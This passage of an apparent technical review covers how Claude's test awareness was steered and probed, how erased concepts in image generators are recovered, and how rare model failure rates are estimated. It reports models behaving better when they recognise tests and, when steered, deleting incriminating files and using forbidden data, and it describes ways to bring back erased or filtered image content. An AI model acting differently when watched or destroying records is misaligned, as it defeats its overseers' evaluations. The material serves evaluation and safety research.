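Training may have suppressed misconduct partly by making the model better at recognizing tests, in which case inhibiting this recognition revealed how it would otherwise act. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behavior depended partly on test awareness, but that the model had also improved in other ways. An earlier snapshot from the same training run supports both conclusions. It misbehaved slightly even without steering, and inhibition increased its misconduct more than the finished model's, in some cases beyond Sonnet 4's rate. If later training had only taught the model to recognize tests, inhibition should have made both versions behave about equally badly.

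Anthropic also tested whether the features' activity was linked to misalignment in unsteered responses. It sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four of the features predicted slightly better than chance which responses were misaligned. The features therefore seem to play a small part in the model's normal behavior.

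A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test isn't necessarily deceiving its testers. Anthropic suggests that recognizing the test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

Steering may instead have impaired the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing it, which is unusual for misconduct without steering. It may have taken every action the scenario offered without thinking about the consequences. Steering equally strongly with random features caused no misconduct, which is good evidence against a crude version of this explanation.

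Another transcript is evidence against the explanation that steering impaired the model's reasoning. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature inhibited, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that doing so violated the rules, so it understood the rule it was breaking. But one transcript cannot rule out subtler damage, and vectors of the same length may not do the same amount of damage. A stronger control would measure how much each vector harms performance on unrelated tasks and compare vectors that harm it equally.

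The vectors may also mix test awareness with other concepts. Anthropic considers this less likely because its prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behavior and its features don't appear to represent ethics. This argument is weakest for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which promotes the word "fraud". Many honeypots give the model a chance to falsify or destroy records, and inhibiting this feature might make the model worse at noticing that an action is fraudulent, whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

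The misconduct does not clearly count as recovered under the definitions used so far. To establish that it was, the same steering would have to have less effect on a comparable model that never had the tendency. Sonnet 4 does not provide that comparison because it is a different model with more misconduct to begin with. The results show that directions related to test awareness influence conduct on some tests, but not how Sonnet 4.5 would act in a real situation that it believed to be real.

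### Why similar vectors have different effects

Vectors meant to capture the same concept can work very differently depending on where their activations come from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward behaviors such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing a request or answering with nonsense. They kept the methods of building and adding vectors the same and varied only the texts and token positions that supplied the activations. A response counted as a success only if it showed the behavior and remained readable.

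Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behavior. These figures use the best layers and strengths for each kind of vector, but the prompt vectors also did better when the researchers chose the settings on separate questions.

Ye and colleagues argue that steering works best with activations from just before a behavior, when the network is preparing to produce it. Activations from afterward mostly record what the text already says. Tasks such as naming antonyms test this cleanly, because the model has nothing left to do once it has answered "big" with "small". Vectors from just before the answer steered the models far better than vectors from texts that included the answer. Ye and colleagues report that an earlier study of a few personality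 traits reached a different conclusion about which source texts work.

Even well-chosen activations contain a lot of unrelated material, such as the chat format and the question. Ye and colleagues measured this by removing the instruction and examples that called for the behavior while keeping the final question and the start of the answer. In Gemma and Qwen, activations with and without the instruction and examples had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For Gemma, subtracting the shared part raised the success rate of vectors made by simple averaging from 28.8% to 60.1% with ordinary contrasting examples, and to 86.3% with the closely matched ones.

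The two unlearning studies fit this account. Both took activations from just before the answer, so the position does not explain why their results differed, but they subtracted different things. Xiang and colleagues gave identical questions to two models, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's largely removed the content of the questions and left the effect of unlearning.

The Claude vectors were less carefully matched. The four derived from contrasting prompts each came from a single pair, so averaging could not remove quirks of wording. One pair contrasted a statement that the assistant is being tested with no statement at all, so its vector may also represent being told anything about the assistant. If steering with such a vector changes behavior, the cause may be something other than test awareness, and if it has no effect, the vector may represent test awareness poorly.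 Ye and colleagues studied vectors that produce a behavior rather than inhibit it, so applying their findings to Claude is an inference.

### Test awareness in later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included another experiment on inhibiting test awareness. It also covered the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and of being graded during training.

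By June, Anthropic was using similar vectors for measurement. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company checked how far the activations already pointed along three vectors, a technique called probing, without adding the vectors to the activations. One vector came from the pair of sentences about testing and conversation that Anthropic had used in 2025. The other two were averaged over many automatically written prompts, which should make them less dependent on the wording of any one pair.

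The probes could distinguish real coding sessions from fully invented audit scenarios, but not from scenarios based on those sessions. Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested in about 6% of the audit transcripts, considerably more often than earlier models did. Anthropic says test awareness has so far had only modest effects on behavior.

The inhibition experiments were meant to find out how a model would act if it did not recognize a test, which a probe cannot show. Researchers can also study this without altering the activations by using more realistic scenarios, which give the model fewer signs of a test. But Anthropic notes that for some high-stakes situations there may be no real transcripts to base a scenario on.

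## Guidance scale and erased concepts in image generators

Image generators have an amplifier built in. The guidance scale, w, usually multiplies the difference between the noise predictions made with the prompt (conditional) and without it (unconditional):

prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the conditional prediction. Larger values exaggerate whatever difference the prompt makes. The guidance formula is the contrastive decoding formula with w = 1 + α, applied to one network with and without a prompt. Stable Diffusion's default is w = 7.5, so ordinary use already strongly amplifies the prompt's effect.

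Whether raising w further brings back a concept that developers erased depends on what the concept's name still contributes to the prediction.

### What a larger guidance scale does after erasure

Suppose that before erasure, adding "Van Gogh" to a prompt shifted the conditional prediction by one unit in some direction. The table shows how many units of that shift reach the final prediction.

| Effect of the name after erasure | w = 7.5 | w = 20 |
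|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (no erasure) | 7.5 | 20 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 5% of the original | 0.375 | 1 |
| Equal and opposite | −7.5 | −20 |

If erasure leaves the name "Van Gogh" with no effect, the guidance scale w multiplies zero, and no value of w can restore the style. If erasure instead makes "Van Gogh" act like "artist", a larger w only strengthens the generic look of an artist's work. Guidance amplifies only what the prompt contributes, so the model may still be able to paint like Van Gogh in either case. Failing to recover the style by raising w is therefore weak evidence that erasure removed it.

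If 5% of the effect survives, raising the guidance scale w from 7.5 to 20 increases the style from 0.375 units to 1, still far below the intact model's 7.5. Matching the intact model would take a w of 150. Guidance also multiplies the rest of the prompt. The sunflowers and the vase would be about 2.7 times as strong as usual at w = 20 and 20 times at w = 150, so the picture could become badly distorted before the style returned.

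The last row describes a model that learned to point away from the concept. ESD, a widely used erasure method, trains the network toward such a target, which Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, write as

target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional)

Both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model, and η sets the strength of the erasure. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) sets η to 1, as in the table. If training reaches the target and leaves the unconditional prediction unchanged, the concept's name contributes −η units, which guidance multiplies by w to give −wη. Raising the guidance scale then pushes the picture further from the concept, so more guidance does not always recover what erasure suppressed.

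Real models may not fit any one row, because training only approximates its target and a name's effect can differ between denoising steps. Each step also starts from the picture the previous one produced, so a small residue could build up or fade. Some newer models, such as FLUX Dev, take the guidance scale as an input to the network, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). The arithmetic above doesn't apply to them, because nothing outside the network multiplies the difference.

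No published experiment appears to have raised the guidance scale on a model with an erased concept and measured whether the concept came back. Direct evidence is therefore weaker for this setting than for temperature, contrastive decoding or activation steering. *Haste Makes Waste?* varied the scale on FLUX, but to study the direction that erasure training uses, which became longer as guidance increased. Evaluations of erasure tend to keep the scale fixed, much as tests of unlearning tend to use greedy decoding. For example, the benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (2025) always uses 7.5.

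The missing experiment would be easy to run. A tester could generate images from an erased model at several guidance scales, using the same prompts and starting noise at each scale, and count how often the concept appears in pictures that still match the rest of the prompt. The control would be harder to get, because it would have to be a model trained without any images of the concept.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

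There is more evidence on whether erased concepts survive in the weights. Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt leads the model to generate something else, but the model may still be able to depict the concept. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to depict the concept whatever the input. Avoidance is a form of suppression, and complete destruction would count as removal.

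They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, and three art styles. Besides ordinary prompts, their tests included the following:

- **Searched input:** an automated search looked for the input that best brought the concept back.
- **Extra noise:** this is the test described earlier, which adds noise during generation and keeps the most concept-like of several images.
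- **Finished picture:** the original model performed the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model performed the rest.

The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on ordinary prompts for other concepts, where a higher figure means the erasure did less harm to those concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Extra noise | Finished picture | Other concepts |
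|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but they differ clearly on the other tests. Lu and colleagues classify UCE and the two versions of ESD as avoidance. UCE and ESD-x change only the layers through which the prompt influences the image, so it makes sense that much of the ability to draw the concept remains. Gradient ascent comes closest to destruction.

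The remaining methods are harder to classify. Task Vector trains a model to produce the concept more often, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. It resisted the searched inputs, but when the researchers masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the model filled in a recognizable version. With STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts, the concept reappeared in 3.2% of pictures when the original model performed five steps and in 21.2% when it performed ten. RECE resisted a second kind of automated search, which had a 7.2% success rate, but not the one in the table.

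Lu and colleagues also increased the strength of the erasure gradually to see what replaced the concept. With ESD, the pictures became varied and drifted toward what the model produces without a prompt. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, they tended to settle on one substitute. ESD's formula trains the model toward the opposite of the concept, but these results suggest that in practice the concept's name has little effect on the picture. If so, a larger guidance scale would do little to move the picture toward the concept or away from it.

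These tests have no control model that never learned the concept, and some of them supply information about the concept. After the original model has worked on a picture for ten steps, the picture may already contain the outline of a church, which a model without the concept might be able to complete. The model erased with gradient ascent scored 3.2%, which shows that an erased model can fail at this, but it also did badly on unrelated concepts, so general damage may explain part of its low score.

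When the erased models filled in the masked part of a picture, they scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the original model. The classifier saw the whole picture, including the part the researchers had left visible, so these high scores are weak evidence that the models retained the erased concepts.

The erasure methods that resisted recovery best also did the most damage to other concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) attributes this to overlap between concepts inside the network. Weak edits leave the erased concept recoverable through related context, while strong edits also alter related concepts that share its representations.

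### An audit of what remains inside the network

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for traces of erased concepts with sparse autoencoders, the same kind of tool that Anthropic used to find features in Claude. Their audit works as follows:

1. Give the original and erased models pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other.
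2. Find features that respond to the concept in the original model but respond much less in the erased one.
3. Add 30 of these features to the erased model's activations, in the proportions found in the original, with a strength chosen on separate scenes.
4. Generate pictures of new scenes, and compare the results with those from 30 random features.

The researchers tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough suitable images. A combination counted as recovered if the chosen features brought the concept back at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher than random features did, and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

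By this standard, the audit recovered 40 of the 67 combinations. It recovered 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving art styles or copyrighted characters and logos. Before the intervention, the models produced almost none of the erased concepts. Averaged over all 67 combinations, the chosen features brought the concept back in about 40% of images, compared with 2% for random features and 4% for features for a different concept.

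The count of 40 is optimistic because it includes every combination for which either of two rules for choosing which layers to modify worked on the test scenes. One rule alone recovered 22 combinations, and the other recovered 37. Earlier test results had also influenced the design of the experiment, which Shi and colleagues call exploratory.

New tests with a design fixed in advance gave weaker results. For cats erased with UCE, the chosen features succeeded in 7 of 48 images and the random ones in none. This difference of 15 percentage points was below the original threshold, whereas the exploratory run had reached 76% for the same combination. In a small test on a FLUX model, the chosen features succeeded in 11 of 48 images and the random ones in 8.

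A classifier can also mistake part of a concept for the whole. Some pictures contained cat fur without a cat, and some of the recovered bicycles were repeated frames that took the place of the person in the prompt. Still, people who judged a sample of the cat pictures found a recognizable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the chosen features, compared with 1 of 20 with random features.

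The main difficulty is that the added features come from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The intervention may therefore have introduced the concept instead of recovering it. The comparison with random features can't settle this. Only adding the features to a model that never learned the concept could show how much they supply by themselves. Shi and colleagues don't determine how much information about the concept the erased models retain.

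In their comparison, the test with extra noise succeeded only 4% of the time with one image per prompt, and it recovered one combination out of 67. Lu and colleagues had reported rates of 22% to 31% for UCE and ESD, but they kept the best of several images. The two studies also used different concepts, so keeping the best image may not explain the whole gap.

The audit adds the features only when the network makes its conditional prediction, so the guidance scale multiplies their effect. Repeating the audit at several scales would be an easy way to test whether a weak internal trace becomes visible when guidance is stronger.

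### Negative guidance as a safety tool

Guidance can also push pictures away from a concept without changing the weights. The simplest method is a negative prompt, which describes what the user or operator doesn't want. The program puts it in place of the empty prompt:

prediction = negative + w × (conditional − negative)

Another method, Safe Latent Diffusion, keeps ordinary guidance and subtracts a safety term. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write it as

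safe prediction = guided prediction − γ × (harmful − unconditional)

Here "harmful" is the model's prediction when it is given a description of the unwanted content. The strength γ varies across the picture, and the term applies only in areas where that content is starting to form.

Kil and colleagues tested four preset strengths on 79 adversarial prompts from the Ring-A-Bell benchmark, which are designed to elicit nudity without plainly asking for it. A vision-language model classified each picture as safe, partly safe, unsafe or no longer relevant to the prompt. The first results column combines the safe and partly safe pictures. The last column gives FID, a statistical distance from the unprotected model's pictures, which measures how much the setting changed pictures for harmless captions.

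| Safety guidance | Safe or partly safe | No longer relevant | FID on harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 3.8% | – |
| Weak | 21.5% | 5.1% | 11.1 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 3.8% | 12.3 |
| Strong | 49.4% | 5.1% | 14.6 |
| Maximum | 57.0% | 11.4% | 18.5 |

Stronger settings made the images safer but also changed harmless images more. The weak and medium settings did worse than no protection on these prompts, though every setting did better than no protection on another set of 142 prompts.

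The column for irrelevant pictures matters because a ruined picture can be counted as safe. Kil and colleagues found that older classifiers, which only decide whether a picture is harmful, often accept meaningless noise as safe. RECE produced no fully unsafe pictures on the same 79 prompts, but 45.6% of its pictures were irrelevant. The vision-language model also makes errors, but it agreed with human judgments 82.6% of the time.

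More selective guidance can improve the trade-off. Kil and colleagues' own method intervenes only once a picture starts to resemble the unwanted concept, then finds the affected regions and steers them toward a harmless alternative, such as a clothed person. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, 96.2% of its pictures were safe or partly safe, and its FID on harmless captions was 6.3. Removing the timing check lowered the average safety rate across seven other sets of prompts from 73.6% to 63.8%.

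The trade-off persists when developers train negative guidance into the weights. Shakibania and colleagues adapted ESD's target to act on logits in image generators that produce pictures token by token. In one such model, Emu3-Gen, raising η from 1 to 2 cut the share of Ring-A-Bell prompts that produced nudity from 11.6% to 5.3%. But FID, this time measured on a general set of prompts, rose from 15.3 to 25.6, compared with 12.1 for the original model. In another model, Liquid, raising η from 1 to 4 made the pictures slightly worse without reducing the share of these prompts that produced nudity.

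Raising the ordinary guidance scale, w, can weaken a negative prompt. In *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) explain this using the formula for negative prompts, in which the push away from the unwanted concept is w times the gap between the conditional and negative predictions. An adversarial prompt makes the two predictions similar, so the push shrinks and the result stays close to the negative prediction, which depicts the unwanted concept. A larger w also amplifies whatever the adversarial prompt still contributes.

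In their experiment, raising the guidance scale from 7.5 to 20 increased the number of successful prompts in one set from 27 to 47 out of 95. The number also increased in two other sets, and FID on harmless captions worsened from 18.3 to 25.3. This is the closest available test of whether stronger guidance brings back suppressed content. But the content was suppressed by the negative prompt, not erased from the model's weights, so the result doesn't show what would happen to an erased concept.

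Jain and colleagues propose a different starting point for the formula:

prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − negative)

When the conditional and negative predictions coincide, the program now falls back on a picture made without any prompt, which is usually harmless. At a scale of 7.5, this change alone reduced the number of successful prompts in the same set from 27 to 10. Adding a step that pulls the two predictions together when they are already similar reduced the number to 2. The full method takes 14.3 seconds per picture instead of 5.5. Using it to suppress one kind of object at a time also lowered a classifier's accuracy on the other kinds from 78.2% to 55.8%.

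## Estimating real failure rates from amplified ones

Amplification can show that a model is able to misbehave, but users do not encounter the behavior at the amplified rate, which was about 300 times the ordinary one in Goodfire's test of harmful advice. How often users see a behavior depends on what they ask and on how often the unamplified model fails on each prompt:

deployed frequency = Σ (prompt's share of all requests) × (failure rate on that prompt)

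Several recent methods use amplified samples to estimate the failure rate on a given prompt. Even tiny rates can matter when a model handles many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

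### Why counting failures is not enough

The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is to sample many ordinary responses and count the failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. After 2,000 responses without a failure, the 95% confidence range for the rate is zero to about 0.15%, or 1 in 670.

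Published safety evaluations often leave this much uncertainty. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained not to scheme never misgraded work in 2,800 rollouts. By the same formula, its true misgrading rate could have been as high as about 1 in 930.

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 rollouts without a failure. Measuring a rate that low takes more, because the relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 10 million rollouts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, points out that benchmarks on which models score almost perfectly can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. A model with 99.999% reliability fails a hundredth as often as one with 99.9%, so measuring its failure rate equally precisely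 takes about a hundred times as many rollouts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 responses to each request from each model. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 samples it had given at least one to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

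A second language model judged the responses, and its errors matter when failure rates are this low. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of the requests, even if the tested model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, which more efficient sampling does not fix.

### Extending a line from a less safe model

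Developers often have a less safe version of a model, such as one from before safety training, in which the failure is common. Logit-path extrapolation, which Reichherzer and colleagues credit to Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri, uses mixtures of the two versions:

mixed logits = m × (target model) + (1 − m) × (less safe model)

At m = 1 the mixture is the target model, whose failure rate the tester wants to know. The formula is the one for contrastive decoding, but with strengths that stay between the two models instead of going past them. The method works as follows:

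1. Start close to the target model and move toward the less safe one in small steps, sampling ten rollouts at each, until at least half of them are failures.
2. Move back toward the target model, sampling up to 100 rollouts at each step, until a step produces no failures.
3. Plot the logarithm of the failure rate against m, fit a straight line, and extend it to m = 1.

Suppose the mixture fails 30% of the time at m = 0.4 and 3% of the time at m = 0.6. Each step of 0.2 divides the rate by 10, so the line predicts 0.3% at m = 0.8 and 0.03% for the target model. Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If 100 rollouts at m = 0.6 had happened to produce 6 failures instead of 3, the prediction for the target model would have been 0.24%, eight times as high. Fitting the line to more points reduces this error.

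A test of path extrapolation used Qwen 3 4B as the original model and a version without its refusal direction as the less safe model. The task was to predict which harmful requests the original model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, among requests it had refused 100 times out of 100. Path extrapolation separated these requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts.

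That saving applies to ranking the requests, not to estimating their failure rates accurately, because a method whose estimates were always ten times too high would rank them equally well. Path extrapolation also outperformed importance sampling, but the version tested drew all its responses from the model without a refusal direction, whereas the method of Angell and colleagues searches for a better model to sample from.

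### Sampling from a steered model and reweighting

Importance sampling draws responses from a model that fails often, called the proposal, and then corrects for how much likelier the proposal made each one. The correction is a weight:

weight = probability under the target model / probability under the proposal

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed responses' weights divided by the total number of responses. For example, the failure might be insulting the user, and the proposal might be a steered version of the target model that mostly uses two insults.

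| Insult | Target model | Steered model | Weight | Expected count in 1,000 responses | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Numbskull" | 1 in a million | 20% | 0.000005 | 200 | 0.001 |
| "Fool" | 4 in a million | 10% | 0.00004 | 100 | 0.004 |

The weights add up to 0.005, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 5 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 200,000 responses to produce one insult on average.

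The calculation is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every failure the target model can, but a poor proposal makes individual estimates vary widely. Stronger steering produces more failures, but they may be unlike those of the target model. To limit this mismatch, Angell and colleagues mix some of the target model's token probabilities into the steered model's. They can also use the steered model for only the beginning of a response and the target model for the rest. After the switch, the proposal and the target model give each token the same probability, so the rest of the response doesn't change the weight.

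A trial on 10% of the requests determines the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point. Each candidate setting is scored by the probability it gives to the harmful responses in the trial, and responses that the target model is more likely to write count more. The highest-scoring setting then serves as the proposal for every request.

The resulting estimates generally matched counts from 10,000 ordinary responses while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and it saved more samples on flattery, which was rarer.

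The comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates. A failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 ordinary responses, and the researchers left requests with no observed failures out of the comparison. For one request, they estimate that Phi-4 would respond harmfully about 5 times in a trillion, a rate too low to check by counting harmful responses.

Mistakes by the judge can be especially harmful here. A refusal is usually more likely under the target model than under the steered one, so its weight is usually above 1. If the judge wrongly flagged a single refusal among the 1,000 responses in the example, the estimate would jump from 5 in a million to more than 1 in 1,000.

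### Finding where to measure without labels

Reichherzer and colleagues' method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), reduces the number of responses that someone has to judge. It uses their contrast formula, described earlier, in which α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the base model.

**Amplify.** The program raises α until the failure becomes common.

**Locate.** At each of a range of strengths, the program samples 128 responses and measures how far the amplified model's outputs diverge from the base model's. This calculation uses only token probabilities, so nobody has to judge the responses. If amplification changed only how often failures occur, the divergence would be

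D = P × log(P / q) + (1 − P) × log((1 − P) / (1 − q))

where P is the amplified failure rate and q is the base model's. Once every response fails, P is 1 and the divergence stops rising at −log q. A plateau of 9.2 would then mean that the base model fails about once in 10,000 tries.

Amplification also changes which failures occur, so the plateau is not a reliable estimate of the base rate. ALE uses the formula only to draw a rough curve of the failure rate. It then picks the highest amplification strength at which the logarithm of that rate still rises almost linearly, before the curve flattens near 100%.

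**Estimate.** The tester samples 1,024 new responses at that strength and judges them. The share that fail gives one point on the line, but extending the line also requires its slope. The total failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, and differentiating the logarithm of that sum gives

slope of log P = average slope of log p(y) over the failing responses y

The program can calculate the right-hand side from the token probabilities of the failures it sampled, so one batch gives both the point and the slope.

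In the timing experiment described earlier, 12.1% of responses failed at α = 4.5. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from that setting. With a hypothetical slope of 1.5, its failure rate would be 12.1% × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 1 in 32,000. A slope of 1.7 would give about 1 in 95,000, so a modest error in the slope can change the estimate threefold.

### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues compared estimates for 41 targets with failure rates from large direct counts, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. The lowest of these rates were several in 100,000. Of the 41 targets, 29 involved short code expressions and 12 involved complete functions. With 1,024 ordinary responses per target, direct sampling found no failures for 30 of the 49 expression targets in a wider set.

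They also reweighted the failures in ALE's own batches and tested importance sampling with the selection rule of Angell and colleagues, which they applied to the logit contrast instead of steering. The typical error is the median factor by which an estimate differed from the direct count, so 1 would be perfect.

| Method | Typical error, expressions | Typical error, functions | Responses judged | Responses sampled |
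|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, extended line | 1.36 | 1.39 | 21,500 | 69,200 |
| ALE batch, reweighted | 1.35 | 1.30 | 21,500 | 69,200 |
| Importance sampling with a judged trial | 1.19 | 1.42 | 76,800 | 76,800 |

ALE needed less than a third of the judgments but nearly as many samples. This saves a lot when people or an expensive model judge the responses, but little when a simple program can judge them. On the same targets and with the same number of judged responses, ALE had a typical error of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line fitted to four amplified strengths, as in logit-path extrapolation.

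The figure of 37 out of 41 leaves out one pair of models for which 698 of the 1,024 amplified responses failed. Extending the line would have overestimated that pair's two rates by factors of 10.8 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails, but the researchers added this rule after counting failures for that pair. Counting the pair's two targets as misses would make the result 37 out of 43.

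All the tests used versions of Qwen3-8B on fixed coding prompts. The expression tests sampled without a top-p cutoff, so their estimates could be too high for a service that uses one.

### When the amplified model fails in a different way

The logarithm of the failure rate need not follow a straight line, since amplification affects whole responses less regularly than single tokens. Researchers have observed nearly straight lines in particular models and tasks, and only over part of the range.

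A related problem, raised in an early comment on logit-path extrapolation, is that the less safe model may fail differently from the target model. In the example with insults, suppose the target model also says "buffoon" 50 times in a million, and steering doesn't make this more likely. The true rate of insults is then 55 in a million. But nearly all the insults at the amplified strengths are "numbskull" and "fool", so a line fitted there would still predict about 5 in a million, one eleventh of the true rate.

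Importance sampling would usually give the same wrong estimate. In 1,000 steered responses, "buffoon" has a 95% chance of never appearing, which would leave the estimate at about 5 in a million. If the word appeared once, its weight of 1 would raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is 18 times too high. Over many runs the estimates would average to the correct rate, but hardly any single estimate would be close to it.

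The results for complete functions include errors of both kinds. Reichherzer and colleagues checked what share of the ordinary failures were programs that also appeared among the amplified failures. For five of the 12 targets, the table shows each estimate as a multiple of the direct count.

| Ordinary failures also seen under amplification | Direct count | Extended line | Reweighted batch |
|---|---|---|---|
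| 0% | 12 in 100,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 10 in 100,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 390 in 100,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 720 in 100,000 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Reweighting worked well when amplification reproduced the ordinary failures but could be badly wrong otherwise. The extended line did better in the first two rows, but its result in the second may have been luck, because the second and third rows come from successive training steps of the same fine-tuned model and the line's estimate in the third was about eight times too low.

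Those two rows also show that amplified failures can differ from ordinary ones. Fine-tuning had taught the model to read files with a safe function instead of an unsafe one, so reversing the fine-tuning pushes the model toward the unsafe function. But every ordinary failure in the two direct counts used the safe function and failed the test because it didn't handle an error correctly. Those programs had not been shown to contain the security flaw that the test was meant to detect.

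A tester can't run this check without the large direct count that the method is supposed to replace, but can still compare the extended line with the reweighted estimate. A large gap suggests that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since both can miss the same kind of failure.

Whether an estimate is too high or too low also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token. A method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, and a less biased one often did better when both errors counted about equally. On complete functions, ALE's extended line was about 20% too high on average, while importance sampling with a judged trial gave about half the true rate. A developer deciding whether a model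 is safe to release would usually prefer an overestimate.

### Sampling only from the original model

Another approach, the weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues, samples every token from the original model instead of using a less safe proposal. It writes many responses in parallel and pauses at set points to group the unfinished responses by their activations, and later by a score for the harmful content so far. It then copies responses in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. More of the sampling budget therefore goes to unusual responses.

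Weighted ensemble helps when the definition of a failure changes. In one test, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model wrote toxic stories, then lowered the threshold for toxicity and made a new estimate from the same samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method, which had concentrated on the most toxic stories, was 58% too low. Estimates from the better versions of weighted ensemble were off by 1% to 2%.

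Single runs were still unreliable. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best versions' averages over 40 runs were within 5% of the reference, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the estimate. The most efficient version needed about half as many samples as direct counting, a much smaller reduction than those reported for the other methods on their own tests. A version that grouped responses only by toxicity score did worse than direct counting.

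### Forecasting the worst prompt

All these methods start from a known prompt, but small changes in wording can shift the failure rate by more than the error in the estimates. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

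Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore ask a different question, which is how dangerous the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows. They measure each test prompt's chance of producing the behavior and use the ten highest values to predict the maximum in a much larger set. Their formula is a power law:

−log(highest probability among n prompts) ≈ C × n^(−b)

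Here C and b are constants fitted to the test results. Suppose the left-hand side is 16 for 100 prompts and 8 for 1,000. It then halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 4 for 10,000 and 2 for 100,000. The worst prompt's chance of producing the behavior rises from about 1 in 9 million to 1 in 3,000, then to 1.8% and 13.5%. A test on 1,000 prompts might find no failures even though a larger deployment would include a prompt that often causes one.

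Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

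They also calculate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once. This can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous, because small chances add up over many prompts.

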